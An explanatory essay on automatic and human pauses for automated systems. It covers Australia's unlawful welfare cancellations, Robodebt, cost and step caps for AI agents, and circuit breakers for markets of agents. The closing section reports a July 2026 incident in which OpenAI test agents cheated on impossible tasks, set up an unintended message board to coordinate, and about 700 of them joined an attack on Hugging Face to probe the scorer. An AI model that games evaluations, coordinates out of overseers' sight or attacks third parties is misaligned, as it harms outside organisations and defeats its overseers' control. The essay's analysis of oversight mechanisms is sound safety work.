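Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) has applied to people who must look for work to receive benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, reduces or cancels payments. Private companies called employment services providers set most people's tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the chain that follows when someone misses a task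 without a valid reason.

| Event | Consequence | Who checks the case |
|---|---|---|
| A missed task | One demerit | Usually the provider |
| Third demerit | An interview about whether the person can meet the requirements | The provider |
| Fifth demerit | A second assessment, after which the person may enter the Penalty Zone | Services Australia |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
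| Second failure | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Third failure | Cancellation, with a four-week wait and a new application | Services Australia |

A shorter chain also leads to cancellation. After a missed task, the system can suspend the person's payment and tell them to contact their provider. If they don't within four weeks, they can lose the payment. The Australian Council of Social Service, a federation of welfare charities, reported a million suspensions in a year (ACOSS, 2025). That is about 19,000 a week, nearly as many as the letters Robodebt sent each week.

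The long chain has several human checks, and the fault arose at the last one. Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who kept missing tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when a job seeker missed a morning appointment but came in later that day.

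DEWR and Services Australia left the software as it was. When an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once, and nobody considered the person's circumstances. This happened to 964 people before DEWR stopped the automated cancellations. While DEWR was drafting the law, Services Australia had asked about the new wording and called a meeting about it "critically important". DEWR replied that the change would not affect existing processes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment.

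### The pause and the restart

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers working on another matter question the cancellations |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses these cancellations |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for failing to get back in touch |
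| 27 November 2024 | DEWR tells the Ombudsman |
| March 2025 | DEWR pauses several more penalties |
| 26 October 2026 | Two of the paused elements resume |

DEWR took almost six weeks after the first warning to formally ask for advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused the cancellations immediately in September 2023, but he thought the draft advice of March 2024 gave it enough reason to act without delay. He wrote that by continuing, the department seemed to have passed the risk of an unlawful decision to job seekers. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, roughly 350 happened between the first warning and the pause.

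The pause was also too narrow. It covered cancellations for persistent failures, but the system kept cancelling payments under the reconnection rule and wrongly cancelled those of 45 more people. DEWR made no public announcement in July 2024. When it paused further penalties in March 2025, it disclosed legal and operational failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to ACOSS (2025). Suspensions as a whole continued throughout.

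The number of unlawful decisions is still in dispute. The figure of 964 covers only one provision over 27 months. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled (Antipoverty Centre, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully*, 2026). The estimate comes from an organisation campaigning against the system, and its statement does not explain how the number was calculated.

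A person, rather than a timer, decides when the cancellations restart. The Ombudsman recommended that the Secretary not resume cancellations for persistent failures until satisfied that the errors were gone and that the whole process complied with the law. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) confirmed that the department accepted all his recommendations. In December 2025, DEWR went further and promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider matters such as homelessness and domestic violence before any payment was cut or cancelled for missed obligations.

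There was good reason to test repairs before restarting. DEWR's 2023 fix for two earlier software errors had created a third, which caused 99 wrong penalties against 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte concluded that the computer system was increasingly unstable and that it could not vouch for the system's decisions.

Simon Duggan, the Secretary in 2026, made the October restart conditional on software changes, better guidance for staff and successful tests, according to his *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The restart covers cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. DEWR expects the rest, including the cancellations that began the affair, to return in early 2027.

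The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations on DEWR's advisory group objected that the department had not adequately shown how the new process would prevent unlawful decisions. They noted that the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was bringing back. The head of the department responsible for the system also certifies that it is safe to restart, which is a weakness in the arrangement. Knight Capital's chief executive similarly certified his own firm's controls, although Duggan had two outside reviews to draw on.

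### How far a rate trigger would have helped

The 964 unlawful cancellations averaged about 1.2 a day. Any plausible rate trigger would have missed all of them, because the software was working at its usual pace. The Ombudsman's seven recommendations don't include an automatic trigger, so the rest of this comparison is analysis based on simple arithmetic.

A speed trigger would probably not have paused Robodebt, even though the volume of cases rose about fiftyfold. A trigger set at double the old pace would have fired in the first full week at the new one, but the department wanted the increase. If it had set a limit for a system expected to send 20,000 notices a week, it would have chosen a higher figure, perhaps 30,000, and the trigger would never have fired. If a limit had been left over from the manual process, the department would probably have raised it on launch day as a routine adjustment.

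Even if a trigger had fired, it would not have shown whether the decisions were lawful. Someone would have checked the volume, found that it matched the plan, and restarted the system with the same averaging method.

A strict throttle could still have limited the number of people harmed. About 40 months passed between the online system's introduction and the court's ruling. At the old pace of 20,000 cases a year, the department would have handled some 67,000 in that time, fewer than a fifth of the 381,000 people who wrongly paid. The throttle would also have slowed the recovery of debts that people really owed. A government that doubted the method might have accepted that delay, but this one had automated the work to speed it up.

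### Limits tied to review capacity

A better limit might depend on how many disputed cases the agency's staff can review. If they can review R disputes a week, and a fraction q of decisions is disputed, the system can make at most R/q decisions a week without a growing backlog. For example, if staff can review 1,000 disputes a week and a fifth of decisions are disputed, the limit is 5,000 decisions a week. The review capacity in this example is invented, and the dispute rate is set to Robodebt's reported error rate.

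At 20,000 decisions a week, 4,000 disputes would arrive each week and 3,000 would join the queue. After nine days, a new dispute would wait about four weeks. A breaker set to pause new debts when the wait reached four weeks would have tripped before the end of the second week, however many letters the plan called for. The department could raise the limit only by hiring reviewers, which would show how much of the expected saving came from not examining mistakes.

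The weakness is that the agency influences how many people dispute a decision. If only one in five of those with a good case complains, q falls to 0.04 and the limit rises to 25,000, which is more than the plan. Robodebt discouraged disputes by putting the burden of proof on people who might have no payslips. Long queues have the same effect. The Antipoverty Centre and its co-signatories say that people routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's helpline to deal with unfair penalties, and a caller who hangs up leaves no dispute on file. A worse service could therefore make the system look more accurate. Counting abandoned calls and unanswered letters as possible disputes would reduce this error but also cause more false trips.

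### Limits tied to overturned decisions

The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a more direct measure of quality, but appeals are slow. If an appeal takes six months, a system sending 20,000 letters a week sends 520,000 before the first results arrive. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical.

A random sample avoids both problems. Suppose staff recheck 50 decisions each week, whether or not anyone has complained, and the system pauses if more than five are wrong. If a fifth of decisions are wrong, the breaker has about a 95 per cent chance of firing in the first week. If 2 per cent are wrong, it will fire by chance about once in 40 years. Rechecking 50 files a week is little work compared with 20,000 letters.

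But the sample can only reveal mistakes that the reviewers recognise. Services Australia already checked the quality of its decisions during the TCF error, and the Ombudsman thought those checks were unlikely to have found it, because both agencies believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Reviewers checking 50 files a week would have passed them all for the same reason. A reviewer who accepted averaged income as proof would also have approved most of Robodebt's debts after checking the sums.

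Reviewers outside the agency are more likely to question the rule itself. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, overturned several debts that relied on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. A trigger based on the share of decisions overturned might have missed so few cases. Robodebt would have stopped more than two years earlier if any tribunal finding against the method itself had paused the system until a higher court or a change in the law settled the question.

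The TCF suggests a trigger based on time. A credible warning that a process is unlawful could start a clock, and the process would pause automatically after six weeks unless an independent lawyer had cleared it. This rule would have stopped the cancellations in about November 2023, eight months before the Secretary did, and spared perhaps 280 people. If the warning had been wrong, a month's pause would have cost the government only about $60,000, based on an average of 36 cancellations a month, each costing a person four weeks of payments at the 2025 rate of up to about $840 a fortnight. The main danger is that officials might avoid asking for advice that could start the clock.

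### Legal duties to stop a system

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit than Australian law about stopping a system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, including by overriding a decision or interrupting the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

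Article 14 therefore requires a stop button but no automatic trigger, and leaves the decision to stop to a person. Article 26 separately requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, which also depends on somebody noticing the risk. DEWR already had the power to stop its cancellations but lacked a rule for when to use it, so a stop button would not have shortened the ten months.

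Robodebt might also have fallen outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Dividing a year's income evenly between fortnights is such a rule. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

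Australia's proposed law on automated decisions grew out of a Royal Commission recommendation. When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, the Attorney-General's Department had issued a consultation paper on the law. The paper places no duty on any agency to stop a faulty system, manually or automatically. In 2022, Parliament had required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework for employment services. After the Royal Commission, the Secretary delayed the framework to align it with the wider reform, and the Ombudsman found that this did not meet the legal requirement.

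The framework must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. Parliament did not list a procedure for stopping a faulty system, although the Secretary could add one. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it resumed cancelling payments in October.

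## Step, depth and spending limits on a single AI agent task

Robodebt's software followed the same few steps for every person, so the department could work out beforehand how many letters a week's cases would produce. An AI agent doesn't follow a fixed sequence, so nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take or how much it will cost. Developers therefore usually cap either the number of steps or the spending.

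### The agent loop and its cost

An agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the model's choices. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the two work in a loop. The program sends the task to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as a web search or a payment system, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the reply hands the task to another agent, that agent continues the loop. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer, so unless someone adds a limit, the model's output determines when the work stops.

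Later steps tend to cost more than earlier ones, because the program usually sends the whole conversation again with each call. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text unrelated to the permits in a token bucket. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first input contains P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process

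N × P + [N(N − 1)/2] × T

input tokens. The table uses invented figures of 1,000 tokens for the first input and 500 for each result.

| Calls to the model | Input tokens in total |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32,500 |
| 25 | 175,000 |
| 50 | 662,500 |
| 100 | 2,575,000 |

Doubling the number of calls from 50 to 100 almost quadruples the total input. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. This discount halved the cost with one provider that Zhang and colleagues tested, but cut it by less than 1 per cent with another.

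### What common frameworks limit

Most developers build agents with a framework, ready-made code that runs the loop, and most frameworks can cap the number of rounds. The default below for OpenAI's framework comes from Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of its documentation from November 2025. The LangGraph default comes from the tutorial site Machine Learning Plus, and the others come from CrewAI's *Customizing Agents* and PraisonAI's *Execution config*. Defaults change between releases, so developers should check the version they use.

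| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | max_turns | Turns of the loop | 10 |
| LangGraph | recursion_limit | Steps in the workflow | 25 |
| CrewAI | max_iter | Iterations on one task | 25 |
| PraisonAI | max_iter | Rounds of tool calls | 20 |

Despite its name, LangGraph's recursion limit counts steps, so it doesn't directly limit how deeply agents can hand work to one another. CrewAI has a separate switch for delegation. Its customisation guide lists the default as off, but another CrewAI page lists it as on, so developers who want to control depth should set it explicitly. CrewAI and PraisonAI can also limit requests per minute, but neither does so by default.

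When a run reaches the cap, OpenAI's framework and LangGraph both stop it with an error, which can lose finished work. In the OpenAI forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reported that they couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the task. Trying one more round produced the same error. The error also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as sending an e-mail.

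A limit set by the developer may also not apply to every loop. According to PraisonAI's documentation, some of its internal loops previously used fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50 rounds regardless of the developer's setting. Knight's misplaced share counter left a similar gap, though PraisonAI's loops still had some limit.

Spending limits are often less exact than step limits. Strands Agents, another framework, lets developers cap the tokens in a run, but its documentation describes this as a soft cap and notes that the count compounds because each call includes the earlier turns.

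### Searching code for endless loops

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that lack an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines a project's code without running it.

The tool first translates code written for eight frameworks into a common description that records which parts call a model or a tool, which add to the stored conversation, which decide whether to continue, and which set limits. It then builds a graph with arrows showing how one part can lead to another. Some of these connections are hard to find in the code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer registers the steps and the links between them, and the framework runs them later.

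Next, IAL-Scan looks for groups of parts in which each part can eventually lead to every other, because a program can loop through such a group. It discards cycles that are normally harmless, such as code that fetches a long list page by page. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what decides whether to continue and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Finally, a language model reviews the doubtful cases and can remove them from the list, but it cannot add new ones.

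Checking the whole cycle can reveal a limit in the wrong place. Suppose a program checks an agent's work and restarts the agent until the work passes. A cap of ten turns per attempt doesn't limit the number of attempts. Adding a cap of ten attempts still allows 100 turns, because the limits multiply, as retries do across layers of an online service.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. IAL-Scan found 340 possible endless loops, and the language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers examined these and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had failed to recognise. Confirmation meant that the reviewers found no strong limit in the code, not that they observed a program looping endlessly.

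Of the 68 loops, 17 came from retries after an error or a rejected answer, 16 from repeated tool calls, and 14 from conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The rest included workflows that lead back to an earlier step.

### A loop that only the model can end

One of the 68 is in Bisheng, an open-source project for building AI applications. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot works as follows:

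1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model requests a web search, and its reply has the status "tool_calls".
3. The program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. Because the status is "tool_calls", the program returns to step 1 with a longer conversation.

The outer loop ends only when the model returns a reply with a different status. The code does not count the rounds or limit the time. Its "break" command, which ends a loop, is inside a smaller loop that goes through the requested tools one by one. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the command ends only the smaller loop. The outer loop then calls the model again without adding a result for that request, so the model may repeat it.

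The model presumably stops after a search or two in most runs, so such code can pass ordinary tests. Capping the outer loop at ten rounds, for example, would guarantee that it ends.

A virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again. Each failure lengthens the conversation, and nothing limits the number of attempts.

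### Why 47 projects is not a measure of frequency

The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of those scanned, but the true share with such loops could be quite different. Hou and colleagues also ran two searches that relied on a language model to find the loops. They checked 239 places that only those searches had flagged and found seven genuine loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But the extra searches covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so nobody looked for missed loops in the other 6,285.

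The results also vary between runs. In three successive reviews of the same 340 candidates, the language model kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

The sample consists of public Python projects that use one of the eight frameworks, so it leaves out private company software and agents written in other languages. The count also doesn't measure how often each faulty loop runs. Some may be in abandoned projects and never run, while a single one in a popular product might affect more tasks than the other 67 together.

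### Reports of overspending

Users' complaints provide evidence of actual spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from public reports on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got into a loop while compressing its conversation.

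Khan selected projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either a setting for budgets or token limits or a report of runaway costs. Khan then searched the reports of 21 projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps acknowledged by the software's maintainers, 14 feature requests and five borderline cases.

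A second person, without seeing the first person's labels, labelled each report as a fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment or feature request. The two agreed on 89 per cent of the reports. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. This does not directly confirm the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping by Khan. Agreement was much lower, with a kappa of 0.44, on which of eight mechanisms had caused the problem. Retry loops were the most common mechanism, with 27 of the 110 reports, but the lower agreement makes that count less certain.

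Khan acknowledges that the catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend. Khan searched for failures in projects chosen partly because they had reported failures, and the catalogue omits normal runs and incidents that companies kept private. Khan separately examined 20 popular projects chosen without using the cost-related terms and found relevant reports in 12, though only one person labelled these. Even a perfect count of projects with such reports would not give the share of tasks that overspend.

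Khan also found no case in which a limit stopped an overrun before a user paid for it. A catalogue of overspending would lack such cases even if limits usually worked, because users whose agents stop in time have less reason to complain.

### Several sub-agents and one budget

A main agent often divides its task among sub-agents that run at the same time. If they share a budget, each may check it before the others have recorded their spending. Khan grouped 11 of the 110 reports under this pattern and reproduced it in an experiment.

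Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a US cent. The program estimated that each call would cost 31 units, but each cost 23. The first sub-agent checked the budget, found 60 units available and started its call. While it waited for the model's answer, the second and third checked the budget and also found 60 units. All three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

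Khan compared this program with three safer designs, one of them at two budget sizes:

| Design | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to proceed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
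| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time. The first sub-agent reserves its estimated 31 units from the budget of 60 before making its call, which leaves 29, so the program blocks the other two. In the divided design, each sub-agent gets a third of the budget. With a budget of 60, each gets 20 units, which is less than the estimate, so none can start, while a budget of 100 gives each about 33, which is enough for all three.

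The safer designs also blocked work that fit within the budget, since two calls would have used only 46 units. If the second sub-agent had been made to wait, the locked counter could have returned the first one's eight unused units to the budget and then allowed the second call.

The experiment shows how the race works but does not measure how often it occurs. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that test used a shorter prompt costing one unit per call, and even three unchecked calls would have stayed far below 60.

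Dividing the budget in the programming language Rust also guards against a programmer giving the same budget to two sub-agents by mistake. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, can enforce a rule that each value has only one owner. Khan's budget is such a value, and dividing it uses up the original, so the compiler rejects code that gives it to two sub-agents. A lock works equally well, but only if the programmer remembers to put it in the right place.

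A single agent creates no race condition, and Khan found that a four-line Python counter stayed within budget as reliably as the Rust version, though the counter has to estimate the cost before each call. In another test, Khan ran a task with many retries and a two-cent budget under five existing setups, and all five overspent in every run. Three capped only steps. The other two tracked money but checked the total after each call, too late to stop the last expensive one.

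A cautious estimate leaves part of the budget unused. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. In a trial with a budget of five cents, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only about four cents. Estimates can also be too low for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output may not cover.

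### A trigger based on growth

A budget takes effect only when the money is nearly gone, but unusual growth may reveal a problem sooner. Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that a program applies before it sends the next call. They designed these limits to counter attacks in which a malicious or compromised tool returns needlessly long results, which the victim pays to process again at every later step.

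The first limit caps the size of the input. At the medium setting, this is 20,000 tokens for one call and 50,000 for the whole task. The second is a rate trigger that compares each call with the one before. If p₁ is the number of tokens in the first input and Δp is the increase since the previous call, the medium setting stops the agent when

Δp > 10,000, or when both Δp/p₁ > 3 and Δp > 2,000.

Suppose a task starts with 1,500 tokens. A tool result that adds 4,000 tokens does not fire the trigger, because that is only 2.7 times the first input, but a result that adds 5,000 does. If the task had started with 5,000 tokens, the increase would have to exceed 10,000 to fire the trigger.

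Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against the four limits at strict, medium and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped every attack at every setting. The growth trigger stopped most of them. In a separate test, they removed that trigger and replayed one recording of each of six types of attack. Five of the six ran for two to four more steps and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. A recorded attack cannot adapt to the limits, so it is easier to stop than a real attack by someone who knows the rules.

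The trigger never fires if an input starts large and grows steadily by slightly less than 10,000 tokens per step, although the input will soon reach the cap on input size.

At the medium setting, it wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 legitimate tasks. Both began with very short inputs, which make an ordinary tool result look large by comparison. Counting every first input as at least 768 tokens would have prevented both false trips, but the replayed attacks would then have incurred an average of 5.1 per cent of their full cost before stopping, up from 4.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues worked out this adjustment after seeing the two false trips, so it needs testing on new tasks. The legitimate tasks averaged only about three turns, so the low rate of false trips may not hold for longer ones.

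A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens per call caused no false trips on the same tasks, but it acted later, after the attacks had reached 26 per cent of their full cost.

### Caps on depth and cost

The third limit restricts tool use. The medium setting allows five consecutive rounds with tools, three tool calls per round and 15 calls in total. The limit can catch slow chains that the growth trigger misses, but it stopped all 60 legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth round.

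Zhang and colleagues then made the cap on consecutive rounds depend on how much the conversation was growing. The revised cap interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they had designed the change using those 60 workflows, so this was not an independent test.

At the medium setting, the fourth limit ends a task once its total cost passes ten US cents. Because it counts the model's output as well as its input, it catches long answers that cost a lot without making the next input much longer. It cannot prevent the call that crosses the limit. The highest total in seven constructed tests was 10.5 cents.

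This cut-off also interrupts legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions on 24 tasks, using one model and switching off the other limits. The fixed version stopped the agent at ten cents. The flexible version raised the limit to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent reached milestones, which the program checked against known answers.

| Cost limit | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks stopped too early | Average cost |
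|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 cents | 13 of 24 | 9 | 9.9 cents |
| Raised after verified milestones | 22 of 24 | 0 | 11.3 cents |

Some of the improvement may come from the extra money, since the researchers did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents. The order of the runs also seems to have mattered. The fixed version completed 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, perhaps because the provider charged less for text it had already processed. Checking milestones is still a sensible way to decide when to grant a larger budget, but someone has to define the milestones in advance, which is difficult for open-ended research.

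Cutting the cost of each step could reduce the number of interruptions. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced old tool results with short factual summaries. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another, about as often as agents with the full history. Agents whose program deleted the old results succeeded in 2 of 12 with each provider. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full history cost 21 to 30 per cent more than using summaries.

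Zhang and colleagues withheld their code and data because of the risk of misuse, so other researchers cannot yet check these results directly.

### Step caps or repeated calls?

tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers*, a blog post on running agents, compares a step cap to a household fuse that people replace with a bigger one whenever it blows. It argues that the cap acts only after the agent has taken all the permitted steps, and that teams tend to raise it when a difficult task fails. Some documentation encourages this. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* notes that complex workflows may reach the default naturally and suggests a higher value. Narrative's *Max iterations exceeded*, from a data company's documentation, also lists raising the cap as a remedy.

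The cost formula supports the argument that a step cap acts late. Suppose an agent makes five useful calls and then repeats the same search until it reaches a cap of 50. With the invented figures used earlier, the useful calls process 10,000 input tokens and the repeated searches more than 650,000. Raising the cap to 100 to accommodate one difficult task would almost quadruple the cost of the next endless loop.

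The post recommends checking for repeated tool calls. The program keeps a list of recent calls and checks whether the same tool has received the same instructions several times, for example five times in seven steps, ignoring superficial differences such as extra spaces. It also compares the results, because a repeated call that returns something new may be useful. The program can use the same list to detect an agent alternating between two actions that undo each other.

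When the program detects a repeat, it warns the model and allows it one more step. If the repetition continues, the program stops the run. In the example, the fifth identical search would come at call 10, after 32,500 tokens, so even with the extra step the loop would use far fewer tokens than one that ran to the cap.

This method has gaps too. An agent waiting for a long job may repeatedly check the job's status and get the same answer, which would cause a false trip. Some endless loops involve no tools. Hou and colleagues describe a planning program called LiteRAG that keeps asking the model for a new plan whenever it cannot read or accept the last one. To catch this, a detector that tracks only tool calls would also need to count calls to the model. An agent can also try a new search each time, never repeating itself but getting no closer to an answer.

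To catch wandering agents, the post suggests requiring a progress report every few steps and having a separate process check it. The check is essential because a lost agent may still report progress. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues did not release more money based on the model's own account. The post also proposes a limit on spending per minute, which would catch a sudden burst but miss a slow loop that runs all night. It gives no measurements for any of these methods, so their false-trip rates are unknown.

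A step cap works without judging whether the agent is making progress, and it ends unforeseen loops, provided it covers them. The post therefore keeps it as a last resort. A cap suited to the task should cause fewer false trips than a single cap for all tasks. The agent software described in Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* calculates a cap from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed, though a poor estimate of complexity would still give a poor cap.

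How the system responds to a trip also affects whether people raise the limit. The post recommends saving the agent's work and passing it to a person or a more capable model, instead of returning only an error, as in the complaint on OpenAI's forum. The reviewer can then see whether the agent was stuck or just needed more steps. Each false trip takes some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer could raise the limit for that task alone.

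## Pausing large groups of AI agents: proposals, an incident and rules

A limit on one agent's task doesn't restrain what many agents do together, just as a limit inside one trading firm doesn't restrain the whole market. Agents also react to one another, so a group can cause harm even when every agent stays within its own budget. Two recent proposals are to measure the whole group's activity and slow or pause the group when that activity changes sharply.

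### Breakers in a marketplace for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that many limited agents that hire one another could together match the full range of human abilities before any single system does, perhaps without anyone noticing. They propose that such agents trade inside a controlled market with its own circuit breakers and with monitored gates on its connections to the internet and to real payments.

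The breakers would respond to signals such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. Related limits cover how fast an agent creates new agents. An agent that exceeds one of these limits could be quarantined and given a strict quota of computing power.

The market could respond in steps, first by raising the cost of each transaction or limiting how many requests the fastest agents may send. It could apply either measure to only one part of the market. As a last step, it could pause all non-essential activity. A halt automatically triggers analysis of the anomaly, and full activity resumes once the overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

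A breaker can slow agents by raising the price of each message. Suppose, with invented figures, that the market charges a tenth of a cent per message. An agent that sends 20 messages to agree a $50 sale pays two cents, while one that sends 100,000 messages to probe other agents for weaknesses pays $100. If the breaker raises the charge tenfold, the first agent pays 20 cents and the second pays $1,000. Ordinary trade continues, and nobody has to decide how many messages are too many. But an agent with a rich owner can keep paying, so the charge restrains only activity that is worth less than it costs. Tomašev and colleagues accept that small taxes on interactions have risks and drawbacks.

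They would also keep details of the monitoring secret from the agents, to make the monitoring harder to game. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect predicted by theories of stock-market halts, since an agent can't rush to act before reaching a limit it doesn't know. But agents could still estimate the limit from earlier halts, and honest owners would find it harder to plan for a pause.

### Delays between decision and action

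Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government. The report considers markets that already exist. In one example, a few companies sell energy or insurance, and many consumers use agents to shop around. Every agent works as intended, but when one company cuts its price slightly, they all switch to it. The company raises its price in response to the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too.

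The report suggests a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market, to give companies, regulators and other agents time to respond. It also suggests monitoring how often agents switch across several marketplaces and using circuit breakers to limit the rate of switching or pause it.

A delay can make up for a slow breaker. Suppose harmful actions begin at a rate of r per minute, people or software need T minutes to detect and stop them, and each action waits D minutes before it takes effect. If the breaker can cancel the waiting actions, the number that take effect is

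r × (T − D), or none if D is at least T.

If agents take 1,000 actions a minute and a response takes ten minutes, 10,000 actions take effect before the response. Delaying each action by eight minutes reduces that number to 2,000, and delaying it by ten minutes reduces it to zero.

Whether a delay also calms a market depends on what the participants can see. Suppose 100 agents a minute decide to switch to the cheapest company, and the company raises its price after 300 orders have arrived. Without a delay, this takes three minutes. With a ten-minute delay on each order, the 300th arrives after 13 minutes, by which time 1,300 agents have decided to switch, more than four times as many. If the company can see the waiting orders, it can still raise its price after three minutes, and the agents in the queue have time to change their minds. The operator would therefore need to publish the queue.

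A delay also holds up every legitimate action. Ten minutes hardly matters to someone changing electricity supplier, but it might be expensive for an agent trying to sell perishable goods or block a fraudulent payment. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before transactions between organisations become final, and human approval for those with large consequences.

Some of their other breakers have a narrower scope or a different signal. If sellers' pricing agents appear to move their prices together, the marketplace could suspend only those agents. If many agents draw on a shared resource, such as a reservoir, a level trigger on total use could slow them all. Another breaker sets a maximum load for each person who checks the agents' work. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This resembles the limit on welfare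 decisions tied to the number of disputes that staff can handle. Reid and colleagues would also slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which could reveal whether reviewers are approving cases without reading them.

Neither proposal gives numerical limits or test results for its breakers, and Reid and colleagues say that choosing thresholds "is non-trivial". Neither identifies an operator with authority over every agent. Tomašev and colleagues provide for trained human overseers who can intervene, but only within the market. Reid and colleagues say that a company can stop all its own agents and a marketplace can enforce shared rules on those that trade there, but that on the open internet no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services.

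### The message board of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 happened in the easiest of these settings, because one company controlled all the agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

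That evening one agent started a message board that OpenAI had not intended to exist. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

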